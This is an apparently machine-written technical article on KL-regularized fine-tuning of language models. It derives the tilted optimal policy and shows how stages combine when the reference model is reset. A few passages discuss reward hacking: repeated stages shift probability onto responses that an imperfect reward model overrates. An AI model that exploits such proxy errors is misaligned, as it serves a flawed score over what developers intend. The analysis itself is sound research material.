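# How KL-regularized fine-tuning stages combine when the reference model is reset

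## What does one stage of KL-regularized fine-tuning produce?

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns every possible response y a probability π(y|x), and these probabilities sum to one. The model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. For theoretical purposes, a language model is therefore a distribution over whole responses for each prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy.

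Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it towards the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. A newer variant replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. Both methods produce a reward r(x,y), a single number for each response y to each prompt x.

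If reward is the only objective, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a handful of tied ones, a drawback that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, but the reward used in training is usually an imperfect proxy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a reward model is accurate only for text from a certain distribution, so a policy that strays far from that distribution can get high scores for poor responses.

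The common remedy is a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model, typically the model at the start of that round of fine-tuning. A stage is one round with a single reward, penalty strength and reference model. Developers often run several stages, and some replace the reference with the latest checkpoint between stages, which is called a reference reset. The result of a sequence depends on the result of each stage, which can be derived exactly if the stage is ideally optimized.

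### The objective

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses and the logarithm is natural. It is the average, under P, of log P minus log Q. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, since KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, which is why Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on fine-tuning, warns that it is "not a true metric" although practitioners speak of "KL distance". To estimate it, a developer samples responses from P, computes their log-probabilities under both models and averages the difference.

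For a single prompt, the objective of a stage is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖πref),

where the average E runs over responses drawn from the policy π, πref is the reference model, and β > 0 is the penalty strength, also called the temperature. With many prompts, the developer averages J over them. If the policy can take any form at all, the best choice for one prompt places no constraint on the best choice for another, so the problem splits into one small problem per prompt and x can drop out of the notation.

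The order of the two arguments in the KL divergence matters because the average runs over the policy's own responses. The penalty is large when the policy often produces a response that the reference almost never produces, but a response that the reference produces occasionally adds little to the penalty if the policy has nearly stopped producing it.

Notation varies between papers. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) divides the reward by a constant c and leaves the divergence unweighted, while *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength. These differences don't affect the substance, because the best policy depends only on the ratio r/β, where β is the penalty strength. For example, doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

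Some current recipes omit the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it, that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without it, and that many recipes for training on automatically checked answers have no KL term. The exact result derived from J does not describe training runs without the penalty.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference is the base model π0, which gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is also the rarest, and β = 1. Keeping the policy at π0 gives an average reward of 0.11 and no penalty, so J = 0.11. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2, but its divergence from π0 is log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.605, so J ≈ 2 − 4.605 = −2.605. The optimal policy lies between these two policies.

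### The best policy, and the price of missing it

The policy that maximizes J is

π*(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ πref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

A tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. In the toy case, the multipliers are 1, e ≈ 2.718 and e² ≈ 7.389, which turn 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing by their sum, Z ≈ 1.219, gives probabilities of about 0.739 for A, 0.201 for B and 0.061 for C. Response C is now about six times as likely as before, but A is still by far the most likely.

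The proof takes a few lines. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / πref(y) ) + β log Z.

Now let π be any policy whatever with a finite divergence from the reference. Substituting this expression for r into J(π), and writing the divergence out as an average under π, gives

J(π) = E[ β log(π*/πref) + β log Z − β log(π/πref) ].

The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

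J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, by a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the average of log(π*/π) under π is at most the average of π*/π minus one. That average adds up π* over the responses that π can produce, so it cannot exceed one, and −KL(π‖π*) cannot exceed zero. Equality requires π = π*. The maximum of J is therefore β log Z, only π* attains it, and every other policy falls short by exactly

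J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

Rafailov and colleagues give essentially this proof in an appendix. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) state the shortfall as a separate result in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the argument for an agent's entire trajectory rather than a single response.

The toy example matches this result. The optimal policy π* scores log 1.219 ≈ 0.198. The base model π0 scores 0.110, which is 0.088 below the optimum, and KL(π0‖π*) is also 0.088. The policy that always answers C scores 2.803 below the optimum, which equals its divergence from π*, −log 0.0606.

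J trades off reward against divergence from the reference, but the identity shows that it equals −β KL(π‖π*) plus a constant. Maximizing J is therefore the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*). A neural network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case the best policy under this objective is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*) among those the network can represent.

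When β is small, a policy can score almost as well as the optimum π* and still be a rather different distribution. A shortfall of 0.01 in the objective corresponds to a divergence from π* of 0.01 when β = 1, but of 1 when β = 0.01.

Actual training misses the target by an amount that depends on the algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and measured reward and divergence across 22 training runs. Their own method reached a higher reward at every level of divergence than PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this), even when PPO had direct access to the true reward. Both methods optimize the same objective, so the gap between them comes from how they optimize it, and the closed form doesn't exactly describe the result of either.

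### The normalizer and the effect of β

The number Z, the normalizer, makes the probabilities sum to one. It differs from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = ( πref(y) / πref(y′) ) · exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β ).

A stage multiplies the odds of one response against another by a factor that depends only on their difference in reward. In the toy case, the odds of A against C fall from 90:1 to about 12:1.

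Computing Z requires a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, which is why Wang and colleagues call the sum infeasible. Developers therefore rarely evaluate π* directly. They use gradient training to approach it, or approximate it by reweighting samples from the reference.

Shu and colleagues take the second route. They sample responses from the reference once, weight each by an estimate of exp(r/β)/Z, and train a model on the weighted responses with ordinary supervised learning. With Qwen3-8B, this reached 90.7% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K and 62.0% on the harder MATH. Weighting samples from the same source by the raw reward reached 89.2% and 58.4%. These are single runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but its direction is what we would expect if the weights determine which policy the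 model approaches.

In the odds formula, every multiplier exp(r/β) tends to one as β grows, so π* approaches the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the odds of the highest-reward response relative to each other response grow without bound, so its probability tends to one. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

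| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL(π*‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt (β → ∞) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.122 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.322 | 0.124 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 2.000 | 4.601 |
| limit β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.605 |

The last column follows from the closed form without a separate calculation, because averaging log(π*/πref) under π* gives

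KL(π*‖πref) = E*[r]/β − log Z,

where E* is the average under π*. For β = 1 this is 0.322 − 0.198 = 0.124. Wang and colleagues observe that the tilted policies trace out the best possible exchange between the two last columns: no policy with the same divergence from the reference earns a higher average reward.

### Why a missing response stays missing

If the reference gives a response probability zero, so does π*, however high the reward, because zero times exp(r/β) is zero. The same result follows from the objective, because a policy that gives the response positive probability has infinite divergence from the reference, and no finite reward can offset that.

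Language models compute token probabilities with an exponential function, so exact zeros are rare, but tiny probabilities are common. Under the odds formula, a response with reference probability 10^−20 becomes as likely as one with reference probability close to 1 only if its reward is higher by about 46β. The response must also be sampled during training before its reward can have any effect. Shu and colleagues show that, when the reference produces a correct answer with probability p, a method that relies on samples from the reference needs on the order of 1/p samples per prompt to give correct answers most of the probability. For response C in the toy case, that is about a hundred samples. For a hard problem that the reference almost never solves, the number can be impractically large, and further training on the samples already collected does not help.

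### Recovering the reward from the policy

The equation at the start of the proof also works in the other direction. Given the reference and the tilted policy,

β log( π*(y) / πref(y) ) = r(y) − β log Z.

The left-hand side is the implicit reward, which equals the true reward apart from a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. In the toy case, the log-ratios are −0.198, 0.802 and 1.802, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 shifted down by log Z ≈ 0.198.

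The constant cannot be recovered from the policy. Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt multiplies Z and every numerator by the same factor, so the policy does not change. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent. Implicit rewards can therefore be used to rank responses to the same prompt, but not to compare responses to different prompts.

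Rafailov and colleagues built a training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), on this relation. They start from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The unknown constant cancels in that difference, so the implicit reward can replace the reward. The developer can then fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or knowing Z.

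Conversely, any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is the ideal outcome of some stage, however it was produced. If the reward is β log(π/πref), the normalizer is exactly one and π is optimal. The implicit reward of a fine-tuned model need not resemble the reward its developers used, and the two match (up to the constant) only if the optimization reached π*.

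### The tilt as a Bayesian update

The closed form has the same structure as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is a prior times a likelihood, divided by a normalizer. Korbak and colleagues treat it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior.

Their derivation sets β = 1 and treats exp(r(y)) as the probability of a yes-or-no event given the response y. This requires rewards of zero or less. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting a large enough constant meets this requirement without changing the policy. Subtracting 2 from the toy rewards gives −2, −1 and 0, so the event has probability 0.135 given A, 0.368 given B and 1 given C. Starting from π0 as the prior and conditioning on the event gives posterior probabilities of 0.739 for A, 0.201 for B and 0.061 for C.

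For some rewards, the event has a plain meaning. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the tilted policy at β = 1 is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Similarly, a strict ban gives permitted texts a reward of zero and forbidden ones minus infinity, so π* removes the forbidden texts and scales up the probabilities of all the others by the same factor.

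In this picture, β sets the weight of the evidence. A small β makes the evidence nearly decisive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses the safety of models trained to predict text, describes the update under a strong penalty as modest. Training that maximizes J is a form of variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute. The technique adjusts a simpler distribution to minimize its KL divergence from the posterior. By the shortfall identity, this divergence falls as J rises.

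Although the resulting distribution is called a "posterior", it need not express what anyone ought to believe, because a reward model's score is seldom the log-probability of anything observed and the developer picks β for practical reasons. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. Its more lasting benefit is that it separates two ways a stage can go wrong. The target π* may be bad because the reward or β is badly chosen, or the target may be fine but training may fail to reach it.

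### Where the result comes from

The formula is much older than language models. Wang and colleagues trace it to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975). It entered control theory, the study of how to steer a system optimally, in several forms. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) brings these forms together.

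An early version appears in Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, which considers a system that moves at random between states. A controller may change the probabilities of the moves, but doing so adds the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old to the cost. The best controlled probabilities are the uncontrolled ones multiplied by the exponential of minus the future cost, so impossible moves remain impossible. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the idea to whole trajectories and found that the lowest attainable cost is −log Z. This is the optimal value β log Z with β = 1 and the sign reversed because they minimize a cost.

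Jaques and colleagues applied the method to trained sequence models. They took a network that had learned to continue melodies, kept a frozen copy as the reference, and trained a second network to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the reference. They also applied the method to strings that encode drug-like molecules. One of the techniques they adapted was Ψ-learning, an algorithm Rawlik and colleagues published in 2012. The original algorithm used the policy from the previous iteration as the reference instead of a frozen model.

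## What policy results when the reference model is reset after every stage?

In the first stage, the reference can be either a frozen copy of the base model π0 or the latest policy, because the two are the same. From the second stage on, the choice affects the resulting policy. If the reference is reset, stage 2 penalizes departures from the policy that stage 1 produced, and π0 no longer appears in its objective.

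If every stage reaches its exact optimum, the policy after the whole sequence follows from the single-stage formula. For stage k, let rk be the reward, βk the penalty strength, Zk the normalizer, and πk the policy at the end of the stage.

### Substituting one optimum into the next

Stage 1 uses the base model as its reference and gives

π1(y) = π0(y) exp(r1(y)/β1) / Z1.

Stage 2 uses π1 as its reference, so

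π2(y) = π1(y) exp(r2(y)/β2) / Z2 = π0(y) exp( r1(y)/β1 + r2(y)/β2 ) / (Z1 Z2).

Every further stage adds one term to the exponent and one constant to the denominator. After n stages,

πn(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( r1(y)/β1 + ... + rn(y)/βn ),

where ∝ means equality up to a factor that is the same for all responses to the prompt. That factor is one over the product of the n normalizers.

The intermediate policies cancel, so πn is the base model π0 tilted by the combined reward r1/β1 + ... + rn/βn. It is also the policy that maximizes the average of this combined reward minus KL(π‖π0). Each reward is weighted by 1/βk, so one stage at β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten stages with the same reward at β = 1.

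If all n stages share one reward r and one penalty strength β, the exponent is nr/β, and

πn(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( r(y) / (β/n) ).

This is the optimum of a single stage from the base model at penalty strength β/n. Five stages at β = 1 give the same policy as one stage at β = 0.2. When β varies but the reward does not, the effective temperature is 1/s, where the accumulated tilt s is the sum of 1/β over all stages. Stages at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 have s = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and an effective temperature of about 0.143. With two or more stages, the effective temperature is always lower than the smallest β in the sequence, because a sum of positive terms exceeds its largest term.

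A developer can also work backwards from a chosen effective temperature. To reach 0.3, s must be 3.33. Three stages at β = 1 and a fourth at β = 3 give exactly this value. If β has to stay constant, the calculated number of stages may not be whole and would then need rounding. Shu and colleagues show that rounding to the nearest whole number shifts the log-probability of any response by at most the range of the rewards divided by 2β.

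Several groups published the repeated-reward version of the rule in 2026. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives it for image generators and calls the effect accumulated tilting. Shu and colleagues state it as a theorem and use the term "effective temperature". *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes η for 1/β and obtains a tilt of exp(tηr) after t stages. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also finds that resetting is equivalent to weakening the penalty, but its formula is off by one. The paper numbers the initial policy 1 instead of 0, so policy k has been through only k − 1 stages, yet the formula gives it a tilt of k/β.

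They make a similar mistake in comparing a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a single stage at β = 0.06. They reset every 200 steps and expect the two runs to match at step 1,200. But matching takes 0.3/0.06 = 5 stages, which end at step 1,000. By step 1,200 six stages have ended, and the effective temperature is 0.05. The discrepancy is small here, but if matching took only one stage, running one extra would halve the effective temperature.

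### The running example over five stages

Repeating the toy reward (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) at β = 1, with a reset after every stage, gives these policies:

| Completed stages | Effective temperature | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.322 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.832 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.465 |
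| 4 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.812 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1.935 |

After five stages, the model answers C about 94% of the time, although no stage used a weaker penalty than the first. (The divergences behind these figures are the subject of a later section.)

The average reward rises unevenly. The third stage adds 0.63, three times as much as the first, and the fifth adds only 0.12. Shu and colleagues explain that as the accumulated tilt grows, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. The variance is small under the base model, because nearly every response is A. It is largest in the middle of the sequence, when all three responses are common, and shrinks again once nearly every response is C. Because variance is never negative, no stage lowers the average reward on this idealized path.

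A response's probability can rise in some stages and fall in others. The probability of response B rises from 0.090 to 0.315 over two stages and then falls to 0.057. In stage k, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Zk, and this threshold rises as the policy improves. The threshold is about 0.55 in stage 2 and 1.16 in stage 3, while B's reward stays at 1. Early checkpoints can therefore be poor predictors of which responses will be likely in later ones.

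### If the base model stays the reference

Now suppose the developer runs the same stages but never resets the reference. Each stage then has the same objective, and so the same optimum:

π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Starting a stage from the latest checkpoint changes where the optimization begins but does not move the maximum. In the running example, the ideal probability of C is 0.061 after one, five or five hundred stages.

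The difference between resetting the reference and always using the base model is clearer when the stages have different rewards. If the base model is always the reference, the optimum of stage n depends on no reward except r_n, so a fully optimized stage would erase what earlier stages taught. Resetting preserves the earlier rewards because the new reference already includes their effects.

A fixed reference also limits the reward a developer can obtain at a given β. Huang and colleagues point out that bringing the average reward within ε of the maximum generally requires a weak penalty on departures from the base model, with β of order ε. With resets, β can stay large, but getting closer to the maximum takes more stages.

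A developer can get the same ideal policies without any reset by keeping the base model as the reference and lowering the penalty strength to β/k in stage k. Ackermann and colleagues use this schedule as a baseline in their experiments because its optimum at every stage matches the optimum under resets. If the two procedures behave differently in practice, the difference must come from how training approaches the optimum.

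### The older form, mirror descent

The rule was used in mirror descent, an optimization method from the early 1980s, before it was applied to language models. To maximize a function over a set of allowed points, mirror descent takes a linear approximation of the function at the current point, subtracts a penalty for moving away from that point, and maximizes the result. It then repeats this from the new point. A larger step size means a weaker penalty.

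Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) recall in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* that when the points are probability distributions and the penalty is the KL divergence, the update multiplies each probability by an exponential and renormalizes. Here the average reward, the sum of π(y)r(y), is linear in the probabilities, so the linear approximation used in mirror descent is exact. A stage with a reference reset is therefore one mirror descent step of size 1/β, and the accumulated tilt is the sum of the step sizes.

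Tomar and colleagues allow a different step size in every round. Their algorithm reduces it steadily from 1 to 0 over K rounds, so the steps add up to roughly K/2, about half the total for a constant step size of 1. They work with agents that take many actions in sequence, and they replace the reward with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the current policy's average. For a single response to a prompt, the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, and the subtracted average cancels when the policy is normalized. In longer tasks, the advantage also depends on what the current policy does afterwards, so it changes from round to round and the exponent is no longer n times a single reward.

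Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, compare mirror descent with dual averaging, a related method. Mirror descent penalizes distance from the latest policy, while dual averaging keeps a fixed penalty function and weakens it over time, which corresponds to keeping the base model as the reference and lowering β. In their grid-world test, the one method that kept both the reference and the penalty strength fixed never found the best route. They also show that several established reinforcement learning algorithms, including Rawlik's, are versions of mirror descent.

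### A pass/fail reward

Suppose an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. All correct responses then share the multiplier exp(1/β), and each stage multiplies the odds of success by that amount. If pn is the probability of a correct response after n stages,

pn / (1 − pn) = ( p0 / (1 − p0) ) exp(n/β).

With β = 0.5, each stage multiplies the odds of success by e² ≈ 7.39. A model that starts with a 1% success rate reaches 6.9% after one stage, 35.5% after two, 80.3% after three and 96.8% after four. The probability grows almost sevenfold per stage while success is rare, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

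If the reward is purely pass/fail and each stage reaches its exact optimum, the relative probabilities of any two correct responses do not change. If the base model solves a problem correctly by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, the fine-tuned model does too, after any number of stages. If some correct answers rest on faulty reasoning, their share of the correct answers also stays the same. Any narrowing of the mix of correct solutions under this reward must therefore come from stages that do not reach the exact optimum.

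The number of stages needed to reach even odds of success depends only weakly on how rare success is at the start. Solving the formula for n gives β log((1 − p0)/p0). At β = 0.5, an initial success rate of 1% requires three stages (n = 2.3), and a rate of one in a million requires seven (n = 6.9).

The rule applies to each prompt separately. All training prompts undergo the same accumulated tilt, but their success rates rise at different times. After four stages at β = 0.5, a prompt that began at 50% reaches 99.97%, one that began at 1% reaches 96.8%, and one that began at one in a million reaches only 0.3%. Three stages later, the last one reaches 55%. The success rate averaged over all prompts does not follow the odds formula, so a plateau in the average does not mean that the tilt has stopped growing.

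Resets also change what the model samples during training. Shu and colleagues compare drawing a fixed number of samples for a prompt from the base model with dividing the same number equally among the successive policies. Dividing the samples gives a higher chance of at least one success if the initial probability of success is positive and there are at least two rounds. In the example above, the probability of getting at least one correct answer is 27.5% with 32 samples from the base model, and above 99.99% with eight samples from the base model and eight from each of the next three policies.

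This comparison assumes that each stage reaches its exact optimum, which makes resetting look more effective than it is. 92% of the time, eight samples from the base model include no success. The first stage then has nothing to reinforce on that prompt, and later policies improve on it only if training on other prompts happens to help.

### When the order of the stages matters

For fixed rewards and penalty strengths, the order of the stages does not affect the final policy, because the exponent is a sum. Suppose the running example has a second reward that gives 1 to A and 0 to B and C, perhaps because A is the shortest. The developer uses this reward for one stage at β = 0.5 and the original reward for one stage at β = 1. In either order, the final probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.954, 0.035 and 0.011. After the first stage, however, the probability of A is 0.739 if the original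 reward came first and 0.985 if the second reward did. A developer who tests or releases the intermediate model therefore has reason to care about the order.

The order of the stages can change the final policy when a reward depends on the policy that precedes it. Ackermann and colleagues mention a common case, in which developers keep the reward model accurate by retraining it on outputs from the current policy. If a developer collects 1,000 responses to the toy prompt to retrain the reward model, about 10 will be C before the stage with the original reward and about 61 after it. The retrained reward model may score C quite differently in the two cases, because it would be trained on about six times as many examples of C in the second.

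The composition rule still holds in such a sequence for the rewards the developer actually used. But the developer can't use it to compute the result in advance or to predict the effect of swapping two stages, because changing an early stage also changes the later rewards.

### Counting the same evidence n times

In the Bayesian reading of a single stage, the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood. After a reset, the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. This is sound when each stage brings new evidence that is independent of the earlier evidence, given the response.

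Repeating a reward adds no new evidence, but after n stages the likelihood enters as exp(r/β) raised to the power n, as though n independent observations had all given the same result. In the running example, one stage was equivalent to conditioning on a single yes-or-no event, so five stages are equivalent to conditioning on five separate events of the same kind. Because there is only one reward function, this is like a doctor reading the same test result five times and counting each reading as a new test.

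Reward model errors accumulate across stages, as does the correct part of the reward. If the reward model overrates a response by δ, one stage inflates the odds of that response by a factor of exp(δ/β), and n stages inflate them by exp(nδ/β). Using a different reward model in each stage would help if their errors were independent and centred on zero. Over four stages at the same β, the combined error would then typically be about 2δ instead of 4δ, while the reward the models correctly agree on would still count four times. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many of their errors, so the benefit may be smaller.

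Repeated stages are not inherently a mistake. Developers choose β for practical reasons, so a single stage does not necessarily weigh the evidence correctly either. A developer who chose a large β out of caution may later want a stronger tilt. After several stages, the strength of the evidence depends on the accumulated tilt, and we can infer little about that from the β of any single stage.

### The limit of many stages

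Let M be the highest reward among the responses that the base model can produce, and let S be the set of responses that earn it. As n grows, the effective temperature β/n shrinks towards zero, so the policy approaches the same limit as a single stage with a vanishing penalty. With finitely many possible responses, that limit is

π∞(y) = π0(y) / π0(S) for y in S, and zero for every other response.

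This limit is the base model conditioned on giving a highest-reward response. If B and C both had a reward of 2 in the running example, the limit would give B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.1. For a pass/fail reward, the limit is the distribution that results from sampling repeatedly from the base model and keeping only the responses that pass.

The limiting policy depends on which responses have the highest reward, not on the size of their advantage. An advantage of 0.001 has the same eventual effect as an advantage of 10, although at β = 1 the smaller advantage takes a thousand stages to multiply the odds by e. Zhu and colleagues connect this to reward hacking. When the reward is an imperfect proxy, the responses in S may rank highest because of the reward model's errors, and further stages keep moving probability onto them.

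Huang and colleagues bound how quickly the average reward approaches its maximum. The bound follows from the equivalence with a single stage at β/n. Since πn maximizes that stage's objective, it scores at least as well as π∞, whose reward is M and whose divergence from the base model is log(1/π0(S)). Rearranging the inequality and dropping the divergence of πn, which can only tighten the bound, gives

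M − En[r] ≤ (β/n) log(1/π0(S)),

where En is the average under πn. To cover many prompts, Huang and colleagues measure response coverage by the average over prompts of 1/π0(S), the expected number of samples needed to see a best response. A lower value means better coverage. The average shortfall in reward after n stages is at most β/n times the logarithm of this number.

In the running example, the expected number of samples is 100, and the bound after five stages is 4.605/5 ≈ 0.92, while the actual shortfall is 0.065. The bound is loose because C scores a full point above every other response, so the probability of the other responses shrinks exponentially with n. The bound is more informative when many responses fall only slightly short of the best.

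### When a later stage has no solution

The derivation assumed that every normalizer is finite. Shu and colleagues guarantee this by assuming bounded rewards, though an upper bound on each reward is enough. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes and the rewards have no upper bound, the first stage can have an optimum while the second has none.

Suppose an outcome y can be any positive number, the base model has density exp(−y), the reward is r(y) = y, and β = 1.5. The first stage multiplies the density by exp(2y/3), which gives exp(−y/3). This integrates to Z1 = 3, so π1 has density exp(−y/3)/3, and the average of y rises from 1 to 3. The second stage multiplies π1 by exp(2y/3) again. The result is proportional to exp(y/3), which grows with y, so its integral is infinite and no constant can normalize it into a probability distribution.

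The objective of the second stage shows what goes wrong. Among policies with an exponential density and an average of m, its value is

m/2 + 1.5 + 1.5 log(m/3).

This expression increases without limit as m grows, so no policy is best. The first-stage expression, −m/2 + 1.5 + 1.5 log m, peaks at m = 3. An optimal policy exists only while the accumulated tilt s is below 1, and s is 0.667 after one stage and 1.333 after two.

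With the slower-growing reward r(y) = log y, the density after any number of stages is proportional to y^s exp(−y), which has a finite integral, so every stage has an optimum. But the average of y is s + 1, which rises by 1/β per stage, so the policies do not converge.

Developers cap the length of responses, so the number of possible responses is finite, and with finite rewards every normalizer is finite too. The underlying problem remains, because only the cap stops the growth. If y in the first example cannot exceed some large maximum, the second stage has an optimum, but it places about 63% of its probability within 3 units of that maximum. A third stage raises this to about 95%.

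Unbounded rewards can also make the order of the stages matter. Suppose the developer runs two stages with r = y and one with r = −y, all with β = 1.5 and no cap. If the negative-reward stage comes second, the successive densities are proportional to exp(−y/3), exp(−y) and exp(−y/3), and every stage has an optimum. If the negative-reward stage comes last, the exponents add up to the same total, but the second stage has no optimum, so the third has no reference to start from.

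## Which kinds of training stage obey this rule, and which break it?

The derivation so far treats a response as a single choice and assumes that each stage maximizes a fixed reward minus β KL(π‖πref). The rule also holds for agents that act over many steps in an unpredictable environment, so the assumption about the objective matters more. Several standard training methods optimize a different objective, including some whose descriptions mention a KL penalty.

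### Tasks with many steps

At step t, an assistant that holds a conversation or calls tools sees a state s_t (everything that has happened so far), takes an action a_t and earns a reward r(s_t, a_t). The environment then draws the next state at random, for example by adding a user's reply or a tool's output. The environment's probabilities are the same under any two policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the policies' episode probabilities. The KL divergence over whole episodes is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each state, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*.

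Let V1(s) be the highest expected future reward, minus penalty, that any policy can obtain from state s in stage 1, and let Q1(s,a) = r1(s,a) + E[V1(s′)], where s′ is the next state. At each state, the agent then faces the single-choice problem with Q1 as the reward, so

π1(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp( (Q1(s,a) − V1(s)) / β1 ).

The difference A1 = Q1 − V1 is the soft advantage of the action, and log(π1/π0) = A1/β1. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this relation for language models, with each token as an action. Appending a token involves no chance, so the advantages over a response add up to the total reward minus V1(s_0). A random environment contributes one more sum:

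Σ A1(s_t,a_t) = Σ r1(s_t,a_t) − V1(s_0) + Σ ( E[V1(s_{t+1}) | s_t,a_t] − V1(s_{t+1}) ).

Each term in the last sum is the difference between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state the environment draws. These terms average to zero under every policy, because the draw comes after the action and the policy affects it only through that action.

Stage 2 has π1 as its reference. Since log(π/π1) = log(π/π0) − A1/β1, its objective is

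E[Σ r2] − β2 KL(π‖π1) = E[ Σ (r2 + (β2/β1) r1) ] − β2 KL(π‖π0) − (β2/β1) E[V1(s_0)].

The last term is the same for every policy, so stage 2 is equivalent to a single stage from the base model with reward r2 + (β2/β1) r1 and penalty strength β2. Dividing by β2 gives the combined reward r1/β1 + r2/β2, and the same argument applies to further stages.

In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show a closely related result for simulated robots: adding a multiple of an old policy's log-probabilities to a new reward has the same effect as adding the old policy's reward, even if that reward is unknown. This requires the old policy to be optimal for its reward plus a bonus for randomness, and they acknowledge that real policies often are not.

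In a random environment, the two objectives are equivalent, but the result is no longer a tilt of whole episodes. Suppose an assistant can either answer at once for a reward of 1 or call a tool that earns 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The base model does each half the time, and β = 1. Both actions have an expected reward of 1, so any number of stages leaves the policy unchanged. Multiplying each episode's probability by exp(reward) would raise the share of tool calls to 61% and the tool's success rate to 88%, but no policy can change how often the tool works.

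The argument also requires both stages to use the same environment. If the developer changes the tools or the simulated users, the extra terms no longer average to zero, and π1 carries over advantages from the old environment. Each stage must be run to convergence, whereas the method of Tomar and colleagues takes only one step using the current policy's advantages.

### Supervised and distillation stages

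Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a fixed set of example responses. Its loss contains no reward or reference model, so the latest checkpoint is only a starting point. If training reaches its optimum, the model reproduces the distribution of the examples, whatever it did before.

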